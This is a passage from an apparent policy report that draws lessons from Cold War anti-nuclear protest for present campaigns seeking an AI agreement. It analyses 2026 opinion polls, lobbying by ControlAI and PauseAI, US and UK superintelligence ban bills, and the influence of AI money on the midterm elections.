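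Wittner's best evidence on the test ban comes from the officials involved. President Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, described "popular and diplomatic pressure" for arms limits that the United States could resist only by losing the goodwill of its allies and many of its own people. Eisenhower said testing was "not evil" but complained that people had come to believe it was. In November 1961 President Kennedy told his National Security Council he doubted that he could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons". He later asked Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to help prepare the way for a treaty when he met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that world opinion was the main reason for the treaty.

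The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably explains why the test ban treaty came when it did, and the protests explain why it was about testing and not, say, missiles. The crisis is the usual rival explanation to the protests, because it frightened the American and Soviet leaders and they had a treaty within ten months. But a test ban was already under discussion before the crisis. The Soviet Union had paused its tests in 1958, and the United States and Britain had joined it later that year. That pause collapsed in 1961, so protest alone hadn't produced anything lasting.

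Ford adds that Eisenhower had military reasons. He accepted the idea of a ban on atmospheric tests only after American scientists could test underground and thought they could detect Soviet violations. His advisers also believed that an immediate halt would stop the Soviets from correcting a flaw in their hydrogen bomb. This shows that security interests shaped the terms, as Knopf agrees. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) concludes that protest can put arms control on the agenda and help a treaty through the Senate, but has little influence on the details settled in between. Eisenhower had his own arms control proposals and wasn't drawn to a test ban until protest at home and abroad made it the priority.

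The Freeze followed the same pattern. Knopf writes that the Reagan administration wanted to finish modernizing its nuclear weapons before negotiating, and that the movement made it negotiate sooner. But the first American proposal, in June 1982, the month of the New York rally, was not what the marchers wanted. According to Ford, it would have allowed each side 110 of the heaviest missiles. The United States could still have built all 100 of its planned MX missiles, while the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about two thirds of its heavy missiles.

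Ford's argument is most convincing for the INF Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union had deployed new medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. Protesters opposed American plans to deploy missiles in response, but Reagan sent them in 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to give up its own in exchange. A freeze in 1982 would have left in place the Soviet missiles that the treaty eliminated.

But the deal both sides accepted began as an American offer, known as the zero option, to remove all such missiles. Wittner says Reagan endorsed it to calm the protests. When Mikhail Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted, several leading Republicans were horrified, but Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought withdrawing the offer would be "political dynamite". So the treaty seems to have needed the protests, the American missiles and Gorbachev.

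Gorbachev can't account for every change in Washington, because some came before he took power in March 1985. Reagan began saying publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. In October 1983 he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He made that proposal in a speech three months later.

Wittner still claims too much. The Wilson Center reports that he credits public pressure even for President Harry Truman's decision to explore the Baruch Plan in 1946, but Ford notes that the disarmament movement had little strength then. The SALT talks also weaken Wittner's case, since Knopf concedes that they began when there was no sizeable protest against nuclear weapons. *An Intellectual Activist*, a sympathetic review of Wittner's work in New Politics, also finds that he sometimes overstates the movement's successes.

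Knopf also tested his claim statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Ford objects that Knopf pays too little attention to what was happening between the superpowers. A frightening year may both bring people into the streets and make a president want to negotiate, so protests and interest in talks would rise together even if the protests changed nothing. The statistics alone can't settle this, which makes the officials' own words more valuable, and these support Knopf's narrower claim much better than Wittner's.

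### Four routes to influence

In his 1998 book, Knopf distinguishes three ways in which protest can affect policy, and his later paper adds a fourth.

Politicians worry about losing votes over an issue in a close election. The nuclear freeze campaign is the clearest example, because referendums showed how popular it was two years before Reagan ran for re-election.

Protesters can also work with sympathetic insiders. Cousins worked with Kennedy before 1963, and later campaigners worked with Congress to stop underground tests. The House voted in August 1986 to halt all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree to a halt. The law, signed in October 1992, suspended American tests for nine months, set a deadline of late 1996 for ending them and required the negotiations that produced the complete test ban treaty. By 1992 the Soviet Union no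 longer existed, so senators had much less to fear from stopping tests.

Campaigners can give officials arguments to use against their colleagues. For example, the proposal to put American instruments around Soviet test sites gave officials an answer to the claim that nobody could verify a test ban.

Knopf later added another route, **moral argument**, which was the main one used by the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons. Many countries quickly joined the resulting treaties, but few of those whose weapons mattered most did. An AI campaign that relied on moral argument alone would probably also win many members, but few of the countries whose AI development matters most.

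### Pressure on one side only

Ford's most serious objection is that protest works on governments that answer to voters. The Soviet Union had almost no independent peace movement, and in 1980 it sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a critic of the arms race, into internal exile. Western protesters could therefore weaken their own governments' position without changing Moscow's.

Soviet leaders tried to exploit Western peace campaigns. They funded the World Peace Council, an international network that opposed Western missiles and defended the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They also supported a campaign against the neutron bomb, an American weapon that kills mainly through radiation, and regarded President Jimmy Carter's 1978 decision not to produce it as a great success. Ford acknowledges that Moscow never controlled the independent Western groups. Still, an AI campaign aimed only at American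 companies would serve Beijing's interests even if Beijing had no part in it.

A demand for mutual, verified limits is less one-sided. The Nuclear Freeze campaign demanded them, but a freeze would have locked in the existing balance, which favoured the Soviet Union in medium-range missiles. The United States is ahead in AI, so a mutual freeze would tend to preserve its lead. The greater risk to the American position is that voters stop asking what China is doing and force their own companies to slow down.

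Some of the imbalance remains even if the demand is mutual. American voters can punish a president who lets talks fail, while Chinese citizens can't do the same to Xi Jinping. An American negotiator who needs a deal before an election may therefore accept a worse one. Putnam's work suggests that voters can partly remedy this by insisting on strong verification, which gives their negotiators a reason to hold out for it.

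Public pressure can also lead a dictatorship to accept limits it had supported largely as propaganda. Even Wittner describes Soviet support for a test ban as largely a ploy to turn world opinion against the United States and Britain. But when those two governments agreed to a partial ban, the Soviet Union had to stop its atmospheric tests too. Xi has said that AI should always be under human control. The United States could find out how serious he is by proposing limits that bind both countries.

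### How scientists reached Soviet leaders

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists and doctors working across borders influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Abrams (2001) explains in a review of the book that the Soviet government listened to them because of their expertise.

Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, was the most important link. He had advised the government on missile defence, and in 1983 he set up a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with American colleagues. He went with Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later. The committee advised the Soviet Union not to copy Reagan's planned space-based missile defence, known as Star Wars, because much cheaper countermeasures could defeat it.

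In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. In April 1986 the American physicist Frank von Hippel visited Velikhov in Moscow and said he had found people who wanted to monitor the Soviet test site. According to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Velikhov replied, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" At a workshop in May, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, proposed running earthquake sensors with the Soviet Academy of Sciences around both countries' test sites. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend, and American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July.

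Von Hippel and colleagues say this openness had a dramatic effect on the House, which passed its test limits that August. They took part in these events, so they may overrate their own role. But the sequence shows how the two political systems could work together. Scientists persuaded a Soviet leader, and his actions gave American campaigners something to show Congress. This didn't persuade Reagan, though, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

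A closed political system could help campaigners. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that campaigners in the Soviet Union had more freedom after 1989 but less success in changing policy. Earlier, power was concentrated at the top, so they needed to persuade only a few people, if they could reach them.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that studies of this kind examine the influence of ideas in great detail but neglect the Soviet Union's economic problems. The criticism is partly valid here, because Velikhov's committee was telling a government short of money that it didn't need an enormously expensive weapon. The scientists might have had less success if their advice had been costly to follow.

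### Who could play that part in China

In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista asks whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders on nuclear weapons, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. He also notes two differences from the Soviet case. China's economy has been growing relative to America's, which makes an arms race easier to afford, and Chinese and American scientists meet so often that any one contact is less special.

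Some Chinese AI scientists have access to the country's leaders. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, to praise his work. Three months earlier, Yao and other Chinese scientists had met Western colleagues in Beijing, and together they called for a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, another senior AI researcher, lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. Neither the letter nor the lecture shows that Xi trusts these scientists as Gorbachev trusted Velikhov, or that he has taken advice to slow down.

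Chinese leaders would also find that advice harder to accept, because they expect AI to bring growth and military power, whereas Star Wars offered the Soviet Union little except expense. A scientist in Beijing would probably do better to start with a narrow danger that threatens the Party as much as anyone, such as losing control of an AI system that can improve itself.

The nearest equivalent to the sensors in Kazakhstan would be a joint trial of verification equipment at one American and one Chinese data centre. Velikhov got permission to let Americans in, but it is unclear whether any Chinese scientist could get permission to do the same.

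## What the public says about slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but their support for a pause, a ban or a deal with China depends heavily on the answer choices pollsters give them.

### How Americans answer

AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Public First polled 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico on 13–15 September (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Quinnipiac University released a national poll of adults at the end of September (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the poll's full results on the pace of AI development.

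Two other pollsters take sides. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path", in the words of TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters in September about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

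| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Politico | Pause development or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Quinnipiac | What should American AI companies do? | Stop until there is a way to evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47%, keep the same pace 14%, go faster 5% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or mandatory standards? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
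| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Data for Progress | A temporary pause plus a ban on superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

The polls asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. AP-NORC asked only about speed, so people could answer "too fast" without endorsing any remedy. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits, with no option in between. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which was the most popular answer.

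If Quinnipiac's respondents had faced Politico's choice, the 30% who wanted to stop would presumably have chosen a pause, and the 19% who wanted the same pace or a faster one would have chosen to continue. The results would then match Politico's totals if, of the 47% who wanted a slowdown, about 18 points chose a pause, 12 chose to continue and the rest were undecided. That split is plausible for people who want companies to slow down without stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

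The AI Policy Institute's survey asked about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe. The ban easily beat no regulation but lost badly to mandatory standards, although its wording was the same both times. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That figure is a poor measure of support for a halt because the question came without a counterargument or a competing policy, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them. The ban's 21% against standards is also a poor measure, since some who preferred standards might accept a ban if standards weren't available.

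### Polls by campaigners

The AI Policy Institute campaigns on the issue it polls about, but it can still ask fair questions. It publishes its wording and states the main objections to many of the policies it tests. It also found that voters prefer standards to a ban, which is inconvenient for people who want a halt.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants a ban on superintelligence, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Politico's 48% came from a question that also mentioned the benefits of continuing. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the institute describes "a clear disconnect" between the companies' mission and the public's wishes. But most of its respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway, which may discourage people from campaigning against it.

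Support for a ban seems to be growing. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute found that Americans preferred a ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026 the split was 63% to 17%. Almost all the change came from undecided people. The two samples weren't identical, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

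The September polls also followed alarming public warnings from AI researchers, and the alarm could fade. But 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, which suggests the alarm may last.

### What happens when pollsters mention China

Many Americans want AI companies to be more careful but also want the United States to beat China in AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead, while 69% thought it was important to keep competing with China. Most people in the CBS poll said the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted development to slow down.

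More Americans give high priority to AI safety than to the AI race. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

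Polls give different results when they ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In the same poll, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said that the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead is risky, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Irtafax, 2026).

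An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about the speed of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China leading. The share who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, a large effect for one reminder, but two thirds still didn't choose that option.

Many Americans are also mistaken about who is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead would expect a mutual freeze to preserve its lead. Advocates of a treaty might gain support just by telling people the measured gap.

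### The question pollsters rarely ask

Polls that ask whether people would slow down AI and risk falling behind China measure support for slowing down without China. A treaty would slow both countries and let each check that the other is complying. Few polls ask about such a treaty, and even the closest ones leave out an important part of it.

YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters on 10–14 September for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters. China Review News Agency's *民意反差* (2026) reports that 85% preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the race as quickly as possible. About three quarters of Republicans supported cooperation. The result is encouraging for a treaty, but "cooperation" might mean only a hotline, and respondents didn't have to give up a more capable model to choose it.

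In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), voters supported shared safety standards "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety" by 55% to 26%. The argument in favour included coordination with allies, and the argument against was that China would continue without restrictions, so the question tested an agreement without China. Including China would answer the main objection and might raise support. Limiting capabilities, rather than setting standards, might lower support because it would require more of Americans.

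Trust is a problem. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. People who distrust Beijing might still accept a deal if inspectors could catch violations, though they might also dislike having Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, offer some evidence that people can want both American leadership in AI and international cooperation on it. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, and 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale up to 10. They also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but the most popular institutions were multinational and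 public-private partnerships. People who were more worried about Chinese dominance were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. This doesn't show support for a deal with China, though, because such a partnership could consist entirely of American allies.

A survey experiment could fill a gap in the polling by measuring how much Chinese participation and verification matter to voters. Pollsters could randomly assign people to one of three proposals and compare support for each: an American slowdown alone, a mutual slowdown with China based on promises, or a mutual slowdown with inspections in both countries.

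### Britain, Europe and China

Politico's pollster asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries the same question about an AI pause. Support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that 53% in both Britain and Canada would accept falling behind other countries in return for safety. Falling behind is probably easier to accept in a country that doesn't expect to win the race.

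A September poll by Opinium gave Britons more options. In it, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful AI until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop developing it altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

In a British poll from October 2023, 60% supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, and 78% supported a global watchdog, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). ControlAI, which commissioned the poll from YouGov, campaigns for such a ban. The results are also three years old, and respondents may have imagined very different treaties.

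Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, argues that people's fear of AI has grown faster than their experience with it. He points out that a third of the people in Politico's survey had never or hardly ever used AI software, Magyar Nemzet reports. If he is right, people may worry less as they use it more. But Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it.

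Lundgren and Tallberg also provide the best evidence on Chinese opinion. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented policies that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

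Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Making the rules international increased support by only about 3 points. People in five countries preferred international rules, but in the two countries that matter most to a treaty, Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

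The Chinese result calls for some caution because people in China may hesitate to express a preference that differs from official policy, and because the survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not limits on training. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, which may make it an easier place to start.

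### Whether people vote on AI

None of the figures above shows how many voters rank AI among their top issues, and someone who wants AI to slow down can still vote based on food prices. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't show how important it was to them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published days before the November 2026 midterm elections, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Opposition that broad could affect an election, but only if people care enough to change their vote.

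Voters who do care may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, but the Democrats had gained almost no advantage from this.

A small group of voters could still matter in a close election. Suppose 5% of voters would choose a candidate because of AI alone, and four fifths of them want a slowdown. A candidate who supports one could gain up to 4% of voters and lose 1%. This works only if the opponent takes a different position and voters know it.

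### Whether public opinion changes policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared answers to 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the US government later did. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organized interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only around 43% of the time.

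Critics have found weaknesses in this result. Omar Bashir argues in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of people with average incomes. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien point out in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle got theirs 47%. The government may therefore ignore average citizens less often than Gilens and Page suggest, but their finding that popular changes often fail still stands.

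Rich and average citizens seem to differ on AI mostly in how strongly they hold their views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favored safety over innovation, but less strongly than others did. The two groups didn't differ significantly on international rules. Organized interests may be the bigger obstacle, because AI companies know exactly what a limit would cost them, while most voters have only a general wish for caution.

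Public attention can reduce that disadvantage. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied 39 policies across the American states. They found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more public attention. New START, which had majority support but little public attention, fits this pattern.

A treaty would also need votes from both parties in the Senate. Republicans supported the AI Policy Institute's shared standards by 49% to 33%, with 18% unsure. A Republican senator could probably vote for an AI agreement without angering most Republican voters, but there is no sign in these numbers that voting against it would lose the senator much support.

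## How citizens are pressing for an AI agreement now

In September 2026, legislators introduced bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament that would ban superintelligence and commit each government to seek a ban in other countries. Less than two years earlier, in December 2024, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Neither bill has become law, and governments haven't begun negotiating a ban.

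### Petitions and protests

The main strength of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence is the variety of people who signed it. They include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti also lists Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement doesn't specify which governments should agree to a ban, or by when.

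Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cite the statement at the start of a bill to stop the building of AI data centres, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

Sanders and Bannon also headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, Common Dreams reported. Despite their political differences, they agree that AI companies need restraint, but they may find it harder to agree on a treaty because Bannon has long wanted the United States to confront the Chinese government.

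PauseAI, a movement for a worldwide pause in developing the most powerful AI, relies more on street protest. Its British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest when its organizer began working on it nearly full-time. A year later, according to the organizer's own account, *One year of PauseAI UK*, it had held two conferences, collected 63 British politicians' signatures on an open letter and helped organize what it calls the largest AI protest in the world. The account shows a growing movement but no change in government policy.

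### Lobbying Parliament

ControlAI works mostly through private meetings. About three of its staff brief British politicians on the risk of extinction and then ask them to sign a public statement. By May 2026, after sixteen months, 125 had signed, 93 from the Westminster Parliament and the rest from the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters went on to sign.

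Emails from voters were much less effective. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Asking for a meeting is therefore probably a better way for a voter to influence an MP, although a constituent may be less persuasive than someone who briefs politicians for a living.

These figures come from lgonza and a co-writer, who disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They compare ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns and rank it among the fastest at recruiting politicians. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate. But signatures are only a first step. From 2005, Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs in support of a climate law, and Parliament passed it three and a half years after the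 campaign began. Mass letter-writing can work, but ControlAI hasn't yet organized it on that scale.

ControlAI also has little access to the ministers who would negotiate a treaty. Government records from October 2024 to December 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI.

The statement signed by the 125 politicians calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI in Britain, but doesn't mention a ban or a treaty. On 11 September 2026, a smaller group of more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence at home and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The signers included 15 former ministers. Burnham's government refused to back the ban. He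 later chose the G20 for his Manchester Compact, but the four guardrails he has proposed for it don't prohibit superintelligence.

ControlAI is trying the same method elsewhere. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), one employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and Miotti testified at hearings on superintelligence in Canada's Parliament. In the United States, ControlAI's staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices by the spring.

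### The two bills

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

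The table draws on Sanders and Casar's summary of their American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*; The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*; and ControlAI's British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

| | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI it would ban | Surpasses humans in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting round the state |
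| Limits on other AI | No training above 10²⁵ operations until a new department has safety rules | No automated AI research, and precautions against dangerous skills such as hacking |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| International agreement | Makes it US policy to pursue agreements | Requires ministers to seek a treaty |

The American bill provides for an international agreement, but only in general terms. According to the summary, the United States would pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The summary sets no deadline for negotiations and describes no way to check whether other countries comply. The pause would end when the new department was ready, regardless of what China did.

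ControlAI's draft is much more specific about a treaty. The agreement ministers seek should include verification, a way for other countries to join later, and measures to make them join. Ministers would hold at least one international meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year, setting out Britain's negotiating objectives in the first report. A government that disliked the idea could meet these requirements without seriously trying to get a treaty, but Parliament would at least have a record to question ministers about.

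The ban on automated AI research might matter more to companies today than the ban on superintelligence, because leading developers are already starting to use the systems it would cover. These are AI systems that substantially choose and run AI experiments without a person approving each main stage. Google DeepMind, based in London, would probably be one of the companies affected.

Both bills need definitions that a court could apply. The first American summary covered any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that this describes models already on sale. The House bill's definition is narrower, but someone would still have to decide when an AI had surpassed people in "most" fields.

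The bills also face political obstacles. Sobel isn't a minister, and bills like his rarely become law without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers are considering narrower measures against threats to national security. Both versions of the American bill went to committees. Sanders plans to introduce his again when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

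A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, may have better prospects. Republicans and Democrats sponsored the bill in July, and it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. It wouldn't slow AI development, but a government that agreed to a halt would need companies to have that ability.

### Pressure from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

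The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that they want to be able to slow down later, with someone outside the companies checking that everyone does, but don't want a pause. Not asking for an immediate slowdown made the statement easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but neither had to change its plans to do so.

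In an early count reported in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic employees supplied half of the signatures from those three companies. Signatures from xAI were conspicuously missing. Many of the signers are senior, so the percentages understate the statement's importance, but a slowdown would need the companies whose employees were least keen to sign.

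Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thinks the statement is too soft. He objects that it presents AI as a great opportunity needing some extra care, and that stronger oversight would do little against a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi replies that the vague wording let so many senior people sign. Both have a point, since fewer executives would have signed a demand for a halt, and an official who reads only this statement could conclude that better security measures are enough.

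On 3 September, the state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let outsiders verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They turned to the companies because legislation is slow, but they don't see the framework as a substitute for government action. American companies could test the verification methods on one another before anyone tried them on China. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, so governments may have to grant an exemption.

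### Data centres and the midterm elections

Many Americans first encounter the AI boom through the construction of data centres. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local ballot measures concerned data centres in November 2026, and that voters passed about 33 that restricted them. The main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Landes warns against reading these votes as opposition to AI research.

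Local restrictions can make computing power more expensive, but a company that one county turns away can build in another county or country. The restrictions also bind only Americans. They may help treaty campaigners mainly because people who have organized against a data centre know how to pressure a politician.

The Democrats won the midterm elections decisively. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several successful candidates who had campaigned against data centres or the AI industry. In an exit poll reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

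That figure probably overstates how many votes AI decided. The question combined AI with data centres, so the figure also includes people who were angry about their electricity bills, and a voter can call several issues a major factor. Just before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that polls didn't yet place AI high among the issues that decide people's votes. A strong national swing also favoured the Democrats.

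Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Main backers | Anthropic and AI safety advocates | Investors in AI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
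| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million to help him, so money alone can't explain the result. In South Carolina, two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

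The new Congress will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law and could help write a national one. But the election was not a vote on a treaty. Public First wants more oversight of AI but also promotes the technology, and half of the $80 million it had raised by the summer came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

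### The case against the campaigners

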